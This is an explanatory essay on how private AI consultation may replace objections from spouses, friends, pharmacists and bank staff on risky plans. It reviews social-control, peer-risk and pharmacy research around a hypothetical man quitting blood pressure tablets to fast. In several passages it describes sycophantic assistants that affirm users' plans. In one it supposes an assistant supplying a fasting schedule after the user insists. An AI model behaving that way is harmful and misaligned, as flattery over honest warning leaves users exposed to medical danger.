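# How private AI consultation displaces informal human vetoes on risky personal decisions

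## What an informal veto is and how an assistant might remove it

An informal veto is an objection or refusal that stops, delays or changes a plan, even though the person making it has no legal authority over the decision. A wife may exercise one by objecting to a motorbike, a friend by declining to lend money, or a bank clerk by asking what a transfer is for.

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have been able to discuss their plans privately with an AI assistant at any hour. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that answer questions on nearly any subject. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists advice and support among the most common uses of such systems. Some users who ask an assistant about a risky plan then ask nobody else. If they would once have asked a wife or a pharmacist,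 the plan may now get one fewer check.

### One plan, two routes

A hypothetical 45-year-old man takes tablets for high blood pressure. They leave him tired and make his ankles swell. *What side effects can you get with blood pressure tablets?*, a British Heart Foundation guide by Goss, lists both among the common side effects. He has read about hawthorn, a herbal remedy, and about people who came off medication by fasting. He plans to stop the tablets, take a hawthorn supplement and drink only water for ten days.

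*Prolonged Water-Only Fasting Followed by a Whole-Plant-Food Diet* (Zeiler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people with high blood pressure through water-only fasts with a median length of 11 days. Fifteen of them had been taking blood-pressure medication. By the end the group had come off it, and the median reading had fallen below 130/80. The trial was small and had no control group, and several of its authors worked for a fasting centre or its foundation. It also relied on many people to keep participants safe. Doctors from outside the study examined everyone beforehand, with blood and urine tests, and an attending physician weaned participants off their medicines before the fast began. Staff supervised them around the clock, took vital signs twice a day and could break the fast with juice if someone fared badly. One of the 30 people who enrolled turned out to have low blood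 sodium, which rules out fasting. Despite these precautions, seven of the 29 had at least one adverse event graded as severe, though none was life-threatening.

The man's version of the fast leaves out the doctors. Goss warns against stopping the tablets without talking to a doctor first, because blood pressure could climb to a dangerous level. According to Blood Pressure UK's *Frequently asked questions*, high blood pressure returns a few weeks after stopping. The charity also advises against replacing prescribed treatment with hawthorn and similar remedies, because there is too little research to show whether they work. With some drugs the danger comes sooner. *Approach and Management of Hypertension After Kidney Transplantation* describes a rebound in patients who abruptly stop clonidine or beta-blockers, in which pressure rises above its level before treatment. The man probably wouldn't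 notice the rise, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and he might well feel better with the tiredness gone.

If the man has no AI assistant to consult, his wife hears of the plan first, because he can't easily hide a ten-day fast from the person he has dinner with. She asks what his doctor thinks. He hasn't asked, and they argue. He then rings his brother, hoping for support and the loan of a cottage where he can fast in peace. His brother agrees to lend it once the man has seen the doctor, and rings back on Sunday to ask whether he has made the appointment. At the pharmacy, the pharmacist asks what else he takes, learns that he wants hawthorn to replace his tablets, and declines to sell it to him. None of these people can forbid the plan, and he could still buy the hawthorn elsewhere and fast in the spare room. But he has now quarrelled with his wife and can't use the cottage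 until he sees the doctor, so the easiest way forward is to make the appointment, where he may be given a different dose or a different drug.

A man planning a ten-day fast can now type his plan into an assistant at eleven at night, after his wife has gone to bed. The assistant might warn him off or tell him to see his doctor. It might do both and then, when he writes that he has made up his mind, give him a ten-day schedule with notes on salt and water. He orders the supplement online in the same sitting. His wife may still notice his empty plate, but by then he is on day three, has stopped taking his tablets, and has answers ready for her.

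Even without AI, the man in the second story could have used an online shop to avoid the pharmacist twenty years ago, and he could have found the fasting trial with a search engine. The assistant adds a conversation in which he can raise one worry after another and get a reply to each. Otherwise, he would have needed his wife or his brother for that.

### What counts as a veto

The wife and the brother are confidants, people someone tells about a private plan or worry. The pharmacist is a gatekeeper, a person who can withhold something the plan needs. The brother becomes a gatekeeper too once the man asks for the cottage.

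The same words can be advice or an informal veto, depending on what the listener does. When the wife tells him she thinks it is a bad idea, she has given advice if he considers this and carries on, and exercised an informal veto if he stops or waits until he has seen the doctor. She need not have persuaded him, since he may still believe he was right about the hawthorn and give way because he would rather not spend ten days quarrelling at home.

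A legal veto binds whether or not the person gives way. For example, the law will back a court-appointed guardian who refuses consent. In organ donation, practice can depart far from the law. Joining the donor register in the UK is a legally valid decision to donate. Yet, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Families saying no to donation results in missed transplant opportunities* explains, donation does not go ahead if the family still feels strongly that it cannot support it after staff have answered its questions. In a survey by the same body, 73% of respondents thought that next of kin should not be able to overrule the dead person's decision. *Family over rules*, an ethical analysis of the practice, also refers to relatives who "veto" a donation, and puts the rate of overruling above 10% in some jurisdictions. Relatives have considerable influence whether the law requires explicit consent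 or presumes it, according to Fan and Wang (2019), in *Family-Based Consent and Motivation for Cadaveric Organ Donation in China*. Few informal vetoes are stronger, because the dead donor cannot argue back. This one often stops something good, so an objector can hold an informal veto without being right.

Emotional support is also different from an informal veto, though the same people tend to provide both. Health psychologists distinguish "social support" from "social control". *How Do People Experience and Respond to Social Control From Their Partner?* (Scholz, Stadler and colleagues, 2021) uses "social control" to mean influencing and regulating another person's behaviour, and "social support" to mean trying to ease a hard situation. A wife supports her husband when she listens to him complain about his ankles, and exercises social control when she asks, however kindly, whether he took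 his tablet this morning. A person can have plenty of social support without any social control, so evidence that people feel comforted after talking to a friend or a chatbot does not show whether anyone checked their plans.

Scholz and colleagues further divide control into positive control, which uses discussion, persuasion and reminders, and negative control, which uses pressure and guilt. They also note that people who feel their autonomy is threatened may hide the behaviour or do the opposite of what their partner wants. An objection can therefore lead someone to hide a plan instead of dropping it.

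Informal vetoes work in at least five ways, and the man's plan meets all of them on the old route:

- Objecting. His wife tells him the plan is dangerous, and he has to answer her or live with her disapproval.
- Withholding help. His brother keeps the cottage and the pharmacist keeps the hawthorn. This can work on a man whom no argument would move.
- Watching. *Health-Related Social Control and Perceived Stress Among High-Risk Latina Mothers* points out that shared meals put people in a position to monitor and comment on what someone eats. A fast is an unusually visible plan in this respect. A secret loan would be much less so.
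- Following up. The brother's call on Sunday reopens a question that the man had hoped to leave closed.
- Telling someone else. The wife might ring his sister, who is a nurse, and then two people object.

Some vetoes work before anyone has spoken. A man who pictures himself explaining the fast at dinner may drop it on the way home.

### Sycophancy and friction

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm a user's view or plan more than it deserves. Researchers first measured it as agreement with explicit false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues argue that this misses a more consequential kind, social sycophancy, in which the assistant affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting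 what they said. A reply to the man with the tablets could be socially sycophantic without making the factual error of calling hawthorn a proven treatment. It could get every fact about hawthorn right and still praise him for taking charge of his own health. Cheng and colleagues found that assistants affirm users' actions more often than people do.

Social friction is the disagreement, delay and discomfort that come with involving other people. Its best-known defence in this debate comes from Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Perry's *In defense of social friction*, published in *Science* in March 2026, is a commentary on the sycophancy study led by Myra Cheng. Perry argues that friction teaches accountability and perspective-taking. People are not perfectly attuned to one another, so they criticise, contradict and misunderstand, and each time a person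 learns how their conduct looks to someone else and has to answer for it. Through such frictions, "relationships deepen and moral understanding develops", Perry says in a news agency report published by the Miami Herald as *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*. An assistant that always agrees takes those lessons away, and Perry worries most about young people and people who are already isolated. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Cheng voices a similar concern in a Stanford news article (2026), saying that AI makes friction with other people very easy to avoid.

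Perry's argument is about what people learn over years, whereas an informal veto concerns what happens to one plan. The man might give way to his wife and learn nothing, or go ahead with the fast and still learn a good deal from the quarrel. The experiments behind Perry's commentary also dealt with conflicts between people, where the other person had their own side of the story and might be owed an apology. The man deciding about his own tablets hasn't wronged anyone yet. Perry's argument applies less directly to his case, in that someone no longer used to hearing objections may be quicker to dismiss the next one.

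### The argument in four premises

The worry about lost vetoes can be set out as an argument:

1. Telling other people stops some bad plans.
2. People ask assistants in place of those people.
3. Assistants stop fewer bad plans than the people they replace.
4. The gains from private advice do not make up for this.

Conclusion: more harmful plans go ahead.

A "bad plan" here is one likely to leave the person, or somebody else, worse off than dropping it would. The definition can't depend on whether anyone objects, because then every objection would count as a success and telling people would help by definition.

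People and assistants can be compared by their stopping rate, which is the chance that an adviser hears of a plan, objects to it and is heeded. Any of these steps can fail. The wife may never hear of the fast, the brother may hear of it and not object, or the man may ignore the pharmacist's objection and go to the shop next door. An assistant might hear of more plans than any relative does but object to fewer of them, or object just as often but be heeded less often. Counting objections alone would therefore not give the stopping rate of a person or an assistant.

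Frequent use of assistants does not show that people ask them instead of other people. Displacement occurs when a man who would have told his wife about a risky decision asks an assistant and does not tell her. If he asks the assistant and tells her as well, the consultation is an addition. If he would have told nobody, it is new disclosure, and any warning he gets is one he would not otherwise have received. Usage figures combine all three cases, but the argument depends on the displaced share, the fraction of conversations with people that no longer happen because someone asked an assistant instead. If that share were zero, even an assistant that never objected to anything would not be replacing conversations with family. It could still do harm, because a man who has already received a flattering reply may be harder for his wife to dissuade.

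The argument includes a premise about gains because private advice also does some good. An assistant may warn people who would have told nobody their plans. It may give better information about beta-blockers than a brother would. It also lets people pursue good plans that a relative would have blocked for bad reasons. Someone could accept that displacement removes some useful vetoes and still reject the conclusion because these benefits outweigh the loss. The conclusion is about the total effect across everyone who asks, so it could be true even if this man got an excellent answer and kept taking his tablets.

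People who make this argument often add that assistants should urge users to involve other people. That claim needs its own defence, because it could be wrong even if more harmful plans do go ahead. Urging the man to tell his wife might achieve nothing, or annoy him enough that he stops telling the assistant too, and for another user the person at home might be the danger. Making assistants better at objecting might do more good than sending users elsewhere. The claim could also hold if the argument failed, since suggesting that he mention the fast to his wife is so little trouble that it might be worthwhile even if assistants stopped as many bad plans as wives do.

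## How well friends and family stop risky plans

The argument assumes that telling other people about a bad plan sometimes stops it. For friends and family, most of the evidence comes from research on health-related social control, such as a wife asking her husband about his tablets. Researchers have measured whether such attempts to influence people change their behavior and whether they lead people to hide it.

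### From living alone to a model of couples

In an early paper on the subject, published in 1981, the American sociologists Michael Hughes and Walter Gove wrote about people who live alone and suggested that living with others brings constraint as well as company. In 1987 Debra Umberson treated this constraint as one reason family life tends to go with healthier habits. In 1999 Megan Lewis and Karen Rook studied how social control affects both habits and distress. This work led to the dual-effects model, which holds that a partner's control improves a person's habits and worsens their mood. Küng, Berli and colleagues (2025), in *Health-related social control in overweight romantic couples*, trace the model to the 1981 and 1999 papers.

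Later researchers found that this lumped together very different behaviour. They now separate persuasion from pressure, which Scholz and colleagues call positive and negative control.

In 2022 psychologists at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere drew the research together in the Dyadic Health Influence Model, which describes three ways one partner can affect the other's health. Partners can set an example or change what is in the kitchen, without trying to influence anyone. They can ease the other person's stress or raise their self-esteem, which makes good intentions easier to act on. They can also deliberately try to change the other person's behavior, and only this counts as social control. Most informal vetoes are of this third kind, although someone who cooks every evening might end a partner's fast without mentioning it.

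The model also predicts that people who see a danger will object less often if they expect a row or doubt their partner's commitment to them, because they weigh the danger against the relationship. A wife could hear about the fast, think it reckless and decide that objecting isn't worth a fight.

People who feel supported also tend to report more positive control, though *Health-Related Social Control over Physical Activity* found only a moderate correlation. This overlap could still make persuasion look more effective than it is, because a partner who persuades on Tuesday may also have done the school run that day so that the other could go swimming. The link between persuasion and exercise remained when Küng, Berli and colleagues accounted for support and time spent together.

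### The meta-analysis and the diaries

Scholz and colleagues summarise *Influence in Relationships*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Craddock, vanDellen and colleagues, as finding that positive control had a moderate association with the behaviour it targeted and negative control had none. Positive control was also associated with better mood, and negative control with worse mood.

Most research of this kind compares different people at a single point in time, which makes the results hard to interpret because couples who nag differ from couples who don't in many other ways. Diary studies partly avoid this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Participants record their own behavior and their partner's every evening, and researchers check whether people smoked less or exercised more on days when their partner used more persuasion or pressure than usual.

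Scholz and colleagues published three such studies together in 2021. One followed 70 smokers who were trying to quit and lived with a non-smoker. Another followed 60 men and 59 women from couples in which both partners smoked and had agreed to quit on the same day. The third gave motion sensors to 120 overweight people who wanted to exercise more. Küng, Berli and colleagues later followed 99 overweight couples and asked the partner doing the persuading to fill in that part of the diary.

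In the most recent diary study, *Does preference for self‐reliance moderate associations of health‐related social control*, Küng, Bierbauer and colleagues (2026) followed 137 heart patients who had just come home from rehabilitation and 71 smokers who were trying to quit with the help of a non-smoking "buddy" of their choice. The buddy was a friend in 45% of cases and a romantic partner in 27%.

| Who took part | Length of diary | Days with more persuasion | Days with more pressure |
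|---|---|---|---|
| 70 smokers with a non-smoking partner (Scholz and colleagues) | 22 days | 5% fewer cigarettes, less hiding | Same number of cigarettes, more hiding, more doing the opposite |
| 60 men in couples where both smoked (Scholz and colleagues) | 22 days | 4% fewer cigarettes | Same number of cigarettes, more hiding, more doing the opposite |
| 59 women in couples where both smoked (Scholz and colleagues) | 22 days | No clear change | Same number of cigarettes, more hiding |
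| 99 overweight couples (Küng and colleagues, 2025) | 14 days | 37% more exercise | No clear change |
| 137 heart patients (Küng and colleagues, 2026) | 21 days | No clear change | 5% less exercise, more doing the opposite |
| 71 smokers with a buddy (Küng and colleagues, 2026) | 21 days | No clear change | No clear change in abstinence, more doing the opposite |

The effects of persuasion are mostly small. The smokers in the top row averaged about seven cigarettes a day, so 5% fewer is about a third of a cigarette. The 37% increase in exercise is larger, at about 15 extra minutes, but it corresponds to a one-point rise on a four-point scale of how hard the partner tried to persuade them. The average score was 1.3, where 1 meant that the partner had not tried at all that day, so few partners will have moved that far from their usual level.

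The 2026 study found almost no benefit from persuasion, which counts against the earlier results, though its design may have hidden a benefit. More than half of the smokers never lapsed in the three weeks, which left little for persuasion to improve. Some buddies may also have stepped in only after a lapse, which would make persuasion look useless on the days when people needed it. In an exploratory analysis, heart patients who were in a relationship exercised 4% more for each extra point of persuasion, while single patients showed no gain. Perhaps persuasion works better from a partner than from a friend. Partners also have more chances to persuade, since they discuss personal health more often than friends do, according to *Health-related social control in friendships and romantic relationships*.

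Küng, Bierbauer and colleagues had also expected people who like to manage on their own to benefit less from persuasion and react worse to pressure. Each evening, they asked participants whether they would have preferred others not to get involved. The answers made no difference to the effects of persuasion or pressure. People who prefer to be left alone are plausibly among the most eager to ask an assistant in private, and the result gives no reason to think that a partner's objections would have no effect on them.

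### Why pressure backfires

Psychologists use reactance theory to explain the different effects of persuasion and pressure. Pressure makes people angry and prompts them to think of counterarguments, and defiance or secrecy then restores their sense of freedom. Persuasion is less likely to provoke this reaction because a discussion leaves the choice with them and they may take it as a sign that the other person cares.

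In the 2026 study, each extra point of pressure raised the odds that people would do the opposite of what the other person wanted by 83% among heart patients and 154% among smokers. But such defiance was rare to begin with. On an ordinary day at the start of the study, the chance of more defiance than usual was about 2% for the heart patients and 4% for the smokers. One more point of pressure would raise those figures to roughly 3.5% and 9%. Pressure usually doesn't provoke defiance, but it doesn't seem to help either.

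Hiding a risky plan may weaken informal vetoes more than openly defying them. If a man planning a fast tells his wife to mind her own business, she still knows about the fast and can raise it again tomorrow or call his sister. If he pretends to have eaten at work, neither she nor anyone she might have told can object. In all three groups of smokers that Scholz and colleagues studied, people hid their smoking more on days when their partner put more pressure on them.

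These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way. A wife may nag because she has noticed that her husband is smoking. The diaries do suggest that any effect of control is quick, because Scholz and colleagues and the 2025 study found hardly any link between one day's control and the next day's behaviour. For a habit such as smoking, this means that a partner has to repeat the pressure every day. For a single decision, applying it once may be enough. A man who stops smoking only to please his wife will probably start again within days, but if he puts off taking a loan to please her and the offer expires, he can no longer accept it.

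### When the person wants to go ahead

Nearly everyone in the diary studies already wanted what their partner wanted. The smokers had picked a date to quit, and the overweight couples had signed up because they wanted to exercise more. Their partners were helping them keep a resolution, whereas the wife of the man with the tablets is trying to talk him out of a plan. Persuasion may well be less effective when someone badly wants to go ahead, and pressure may well provoke more resistance.

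The results could also be too pessimistic. In their two smoking studies, Scholz and colleagues analysed only people who had relapsed, because those who smoked nothing had no variation in smoking to explain. In the study of smokers with non-smoking partners, this excluded 30 of the 100 who had tried to quit. If a wife's objections had kept her husband off cigarettes altogether, he would be among those 30, and the results would not include her success.

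The questionnaires also miss some of the strongest vetoes. In the 2025 study, the persuasion items covered whether the partner had tried to convince the other, stressed how much it mattered to them, paid a compliment or suggested exercising together. The pressure items covered guilt, insinuations, withheld affection and monitoring. No item covered bringing in another relative or refusing to lend money or a cottage, a refusal that can stop a plan without persuading anyone.

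The diaries contain some evidence on how often partners object at all. In the study of smokers with non-smoking partners, participants could answer that their partner had not tried to influence them that day. Only 49 of the 70 ever rated how such an attempt had made them feel. Pressure averaged 1.12 on a scale from 1 ("never today") to 4. These smokers lived with their partners, had announced that they were quitting and had then gone back to smoking. If their partners often went a day without commenting on the smoking, a wife who hears one vague remark about fasting may also say nothing.

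Randomised trials give better evidence on cause and effect, and those that enlisted a partner or friend have mostly had disappointing results. The couples in the 2025 study had earlier taken part in one such trial. Some participants set exercise goals with their partner, who then sent them daily text messages. Others set goals alone and received the same messages from the researchers, and a control group set no goals. The researchers found no differences between the groups. The smokers with buddies came from a trial of an app that enlisted the buddy's help. The app reduced how many cigarettes people smoked in the short term but did not help them quit.

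*Health-Related Social Control and Perceived Stress Among High-Risk Latina Mothers* describes a more successful programme in California, a 16-week trial with 89 pairs of mothers with type 2 diabetes and their adult daughters. Pairs in the programme lost more weight than pairs who received their usual care. The programme also included four group classes, eight home visits and four phone calls from the organisers, so it is hard to tell how much of the weight loss was due to the involvement of a mother or daughter.

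All of these trials added organised help to existing relationships, whereas displacement would remove some of the help those relationships already provide. A man might gain little from an app that prompts his wife to text him about exercise, but lose a good deal if he stopped telling her his plans.

### Companions who encourage the risk

Relatives and friends can also make a risky plan more likely to go ahead. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*. They recruited 306 people in three age groups: adolescents (13 to 16), young people (18 to 22) and adults (24 and over). Each person was randomly assigned to take part alone or with two others of the same age, and completed two questionnaires about risk and a driving simulation game that measured risk-taking. MacLean (2014) describes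 the choice in the game as running a yellow light or stopping safely.

People in groups took more risks than people on their own, made riskier decisions on the questionnaire, and focused more on the benefits of risky behaviour than on its drawbacks. The effect was stronger in the two younger groups than among the adults. A figure in a Macmillan textbook, based on this experiment and Steinberg's later work, shows that adolescents crashed more often when they played with friends. Young adults were affected less, and adults drove no differently in company.

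Jason Chein and Steinberg followed this up with a driving game that adolescents, young adults and adults played in a brain scanner. According to Temple University's *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards* (2011), having peers present made teenagers more sensitive to the rewards of taking a risk. On this account, friends make a risk more attractive just by being there, even if they don't argue for it. Reynolds (2011), however, in a doctoral dissertation on older adolescents, wrote that young people often take risks among friends, but that it was unclear whether the friends' presence at that moment mattered and whether earlier research had overestimated their influence.

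Adults can also encourage each other's unhealthy habits, at least at home, because closeness makes a partner's invitations as persuasive as their objections. *Relationships on the rocks*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 10,553 couples, found that romantic partners influence each other's drinking over time, though the effect is small. A husband who opens a bottle of wine to comfort his wife after a bad day is also helping her to drink more. People often gain weight when they enter a relationship, and sharing sweets and salty snacks makes friends feel closer.

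This objection to the premise deserves a lot of weight because Gardner and Steinberg randomly assigned who had company, which let them show that company caused the extra risk-taking. The diary studies of helpful partners cannot establish the effects of persuasion in this way. Anyone who treats talking with friends as a safety check has to explain why friends made these players less careful.

Part of the answer is that the companions were present while the players took the risk, and nobody had consulted them about a plan beforehand. Discussing a plan in advance gives both people more time to think. The companions were also the player's own age and had nothing to lose from a crash on a screen, whereas a wife would have to nurse her husband through a failed fast, and a brother who lent money might never get it back. People who would be harmed by a bad plan seem more likely to object to it than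 people who would share the fun, although none of these experiments tested that.

The evidence on peers is consistent with the premise that telling people about bad plans stops some of them. But it reduces the harm that can be attributed to displacement, because companions would have encouraged some plans and stopped others. If a 16-year-old asks an assistant about a dare and doesn't mention it to two friends who would have filmed it, missing that conversation may do no harm.

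### Single decisions

Almost all of this research is about habits. The studies that Craddock and colleagues pooled cover topics such as diabetes, diet, exercise, smoking and chewing tobacco. People repeat these behaviours daily, so researchers can count them and partners have many chances to comment. A risky plan, such as a ten-day fast or a loan to a friend's restaurant, may come up only once.

The share of bad one-off plans that relatives stop is largely unknown, because there is no record of the plans people drop. A man who gives up the idea of a fast after talking to his wife might not remember it himself a year later. Organ donation is a partial exception, because it is a single decision and hospitals know both what the dead person wanted and what the family said.

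The Dyadic Health Influence Model gives some reason to think that relatives are better at stopping single decisions than habits. It predicts that people will push harder when the danger is severe, and when the decision is a rare one, such as whether to have a colonoscopy, because any bad feeling will be brief. Partners of people in cancer treatment, for example, have applied pressure even when they expected resentment, because they thought the patient's survival depended on it. People may also take pressure better when the stakes are obviously high. These predictions remain mostly untested, and they apply only if relatives know about the decision.

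An invented example shows how much the stopping rate depends on the missing figures. Suppose a wife hears of half of her husband's bad plans, objects to half of those, and gets her way half of the time. She would stop one in eight of his bad plans. If she heard of nine in ten instead, she would stop nearly one in four. The diary studies help mainly with the third figure, how often he heeds her, and they measured it for habits that people already wanted to change. To estimate the others, researchers would have to ask people to write down their plans as they form them, and then record whom they told, what those people said and which plans went ahead.

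## Pharmacists and bank staff, who can refuse

Unlike relatives, some gatekeepers keep records of the plans they question. A pharmacist sees customers when they need a medicine to carry out a plan, and can note what each one asked for, what was wrong with the request and how the conversation ended.

### At the pharmacy counter

In several European countries, customers can buy many medicines without a prescription but only from a pharmacy. The check starts when a customer names a product or describes a symptom and the person behind the counter asks a few standard questions. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* lists five that Dutch test customers listen for: who the medicine is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what the person has already done about them, and what other medicines they take. French pharmacists ask similar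 questions and can sometimes look up what pharmacies have dispensed to the customer over the past 12 months, according to Bedhomme, Pradeleix and colleagues' *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication* (2026).

The answers may reveal, for example, that a customer who wants ibuprofen takes a blood thinner, or that one who wants a decongestant has uncontrolled high blood pressure. The pharmacist can then explain how to use the product safely, offer a substitute, send the customer to a doctor or refuse the sale, and often does more than one of these.

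The man with the blood pressure tablets can stop taking them or start fasting without the pharmacist's help. The only thing she can refuse him is the hawthorn, which is probably the least dangerous part of his plan.

### How often pharmacists find a problem

Eickhoff, Griese and colleagues (2009), in *Frequency of drug-related problems in self-medication in German community pharmacies*, asked each pharmacist to document 100 consecutive customers who described a symptom or wanted a non-prescription medicine. The 109 pharmacists recorded 12,567 requests from 11,069 people and found a problem in 2,206 of the requests, nearly one in five. In 30% of the problems, the customer should not have been treating the complaint without a doctor. In another 21% the product was wrong, and in 17% the customer meant to take it for too long or was abusing it. In the later journal article, *Nature and frequency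 of drug-related problems in self-medication* (2012), the most frequent step beyond counselling was referral to a physician, at 39.5%, followed by a switch to a more suitable drug, at 28.1%. If the 39.5% refers to requests with a problem, about seven in every hundred requests led to a referral.

Three Nordic studies also counted customers. *Prevalence of drug-related problems in self-medication in Danish community pharmacies* (Frøkjær, Bolvig and colleagues) covered staff at 39 pharmacies. For *Pharmacy Technicians’ Contribution to Counselling at Community Pharmacies in Denmark* (El-Souri, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), 76 technicians recorded their customers on five days. Technicians hold a three-year degree and do much of the counter work. *Drug-related problems and pharmacy interventions in non-prescription medication* (Ylä-Rautio, Siissalo and Leikola, 2020) collected reports from 52 Finnish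 pharmacies, most of them over a single week in 2018.

| Study | Who is in the denominator | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Eickhoff and colleagues, Germany | 12,567 requests documented by pharmacists | 2,206 (17.6%) |
| Frøkjær and colleagues, Denmark | 3,868 customers with a symptom or a request | 813 (21.0%) |
| El-Souri and colleagues, Denmark | 2,773 customers with a symptom or a request | 352 (12.7%) |
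| Ylä-Rautio and colleagues, Finland | 55,296 buyers, including those who spoke to no pharmacist | 339 (0.6%) |
| Bedhomme and colleagues, France | None: 3,366 interventions only | No rate possible |

The German rate is almost thirty times the Finnish one, and much of the gap comes from which customers were counted. The Finnish total of 55,296 includes everyone who took a packet from a self-service shelf to the cashier without speaking to a pharmacist. The rate also varied fortyfold between Finnish pharmacies, from 0.06% to 2.51%, so it must have depended heavily on how hard staff looked for problems and how much they recorded. Ylä-Rautio and colleagues suspected that staff had missed or failed to record some problems. The German figure may be too high, because pharmacists who have to fill in a form about every customer probably ask more questions than usual.

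The term "drug-related problem" also covers much more than bad plans. El-Souri and colleagues included out-of-stock products, which accounted for about one in eight of the non-prescription customers with a problem. Many other problems in these studies were minor, such as using a nasal spray for longer than the leaflet allows.

The French study cannot show how often pharmacists step in. Students on placement in 201 pharmacies recorded 3,366 interventions between 2017 and 2025, during one week a month from February to May, but did not count the customers who bought a medicine without an intervention. The study also excluded dietary supplements, so it would not include a refusal to sell hawthorn as a supplement.

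In the French records, customers accepted what the pharmacist proposed in 3,076 cases, or 91.4%. Half of those who declined were used to the product or wanted only that one. This is a much better response than most wives in the diary studies seem to have had, but "accepted" describes only what happened at the counter. Nobody checked whether the customers then saw a doctor or bought the same product elsewhere. In 1,173 cases they had asked for a prescription-only medicine, so the pharmacist could not legally have sold it to them.

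### Advising and withholding

Pharmacists can refuse a sale, but they mostly give advice. In the Finnish study, they counselled the customer in 87% of the 339 problem cases and suggested a different drug in about half. They recommended seeing a doctor in 73 cases and refused the sale in 71, or about one refusal for every 780 customers. In 56% of cases, the customer had not yet used the medicine wrongly, so the pharmacist could still prevent the mistake.

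Advice works only if the customer believes it, or is at least reluctant to go against it. The Finnish pharmacists described customers who kept overusing decongestant nasal sprays after several warnings. If the pharmacist refuses the sale, the customer leaves without the spray, even if they think the concern is overblown.

But a refusal is less effective when the customer can easily buy the product elsewhere. Hawthorn is easy to order online, whereas a prescription drug is much harder to get where pharmacies obey the law. Advice avoids this problem, because a customer whom the pharmacist has persuaded will not look for another shop. Refusing and explaining why is probably more effective than doing either alone, because the refusal delays the purchase for a day or two and the explanation gives the customer a reason not to resume it.

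The power to refuse may also help the pharmacist find out about the plan. Few people would answer a stranger's questions about their bowels and other medicines if they had nothing to gain, but customers who won't answer a pharmacist risk leaving without the medicine they came for.

Pharmacists who withhold a drug can also stop a good plan. Women with symptoms of cystitis often asked the French pharmacies for fosfomycin, a recommended first-line antibiotic for uncomplicated cases. The only recorded reason for intervening was that the drug needed a prescription. Bedhomme and colleagues take these requests as a sign of unmet need. Since 2024, French pharmacists have been able to supply certain antibiotics for cystitis after a rapid test. Many of the women they turned away before then were probably right about what they needed.

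### When staff ask too little

Studies that rely on pharmacy staff's records of their own work capture few of the problems staff overlook. Mystery shoppers can reveal these problems because they know what the staff ought to find. Two pharmacy students visited 50 pharmacies in Gothenburg in autumn 2025 for *Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies* (Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues, 2026). One asked for something for a 65-year-old father with heartburn, and the other for a 46-year-old mother with constipation. Both invented parents had warning signs that called for a medical examination, but the students mentioned these only if asked.

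When planning the study, the researchers had assumed that 90% of staff with a pharmacy degree would refer the customer to a doctor. Of the 100 staff the students consulted, 24 did so immediately and another 13 advised seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted. Eighty-five recommended a medicine. None of them asked about weight loss, which can point to serious disease in people with either complaint. Among staff whose badges showed their training, 35% of those with a pharmacy degree referred the customer immediately, compared with 17% of those without, but the difference could be due to chance. Lack of time does not seem to explain the result, since the pharmacy was quiet or moderately busy on three visits out of four.

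The check failed at two of the steps that make up the stopping rate. Many staff asked too little to learn of the danger, and none of the ten who asked no relevant questions made an immediate referral. Others asked but still did not object. Of the 35 who asked at least three relevant questions, only 13 sent the parent straight to a doctor. If customers in Gothenburg accepted advice as often as those in France, staff would have got about 22 of the 100 parents to a doctor promptly. This estimate is rough because it combines two kinds of study from two countries, and it optimistically assumes that everyone who accepted the advice followed it.

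The students had also made the staff's job easier by asking for advice, which many customers do not want or get. The Danish technicians counselled 68% of those who came about a symptom or a non-prescription medicine. Some of the others, such as nurses and doctors, had little need of advice. *A qualitative non-participant observational study of non-prescription counseling in community pharmacies* covers 275 encounters in seven Norwegian pharmacies, of which 14.6% fully complied with the national counselling standard. Compliance was higher in busier pharmacies.

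In some places, pharmacies provide hardly any check for AI consultation to displace. In *Pattern of medication selling and self-medication practices*, Aziz, Masood and colleagues (2018) observed sales at pharmacies in Punjab, Pakistan, in 2015 and 2016. Of 4,886 customers who came without a prescription, 3,037 bought medicines with no advice from anyone. Their purchases included 662 antibiotics. A warning from an AI assistant, even a mediocre one, could be the only warning such customers receive.

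### Bank staff and brokers

Bank clerks can delay a payment much as a pharmacist can delay a sale. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff in banks, building societies, post offices and credit unions learn to recognise signs that a criminal may be targeting a customer and to call the police. In April 2025, a clerk called about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and had returned to the branch after the roofers demanded another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers to the branch and were waiting outside in a van.

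UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in thefts in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls that led to 136 arrests. The average was just under £5,000 a call. The 2023 total was £54.7 million, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. As with the French interventions, these figures lack a denominator, because they do not show how many customers the clerks questioned. They also omit how many honest customers the clerks delayed and how many victims gave a plausible answer and left with the money. Criminals stole £35.8 million in 2025 through transfers that customers made in branches, but this comes from a separate count, so the two sums cannot be used to calculate the share of fraud that clerks stop.

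In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, has two rules that involve both a gatekeeper and a confidant. Rule 4512 requires firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact, someone the customer chooses in advance and the firm can call if it suspects exploitation or failing mental capacity. The contact has no authority over the account. Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a transaction or withdrawal if it reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests.

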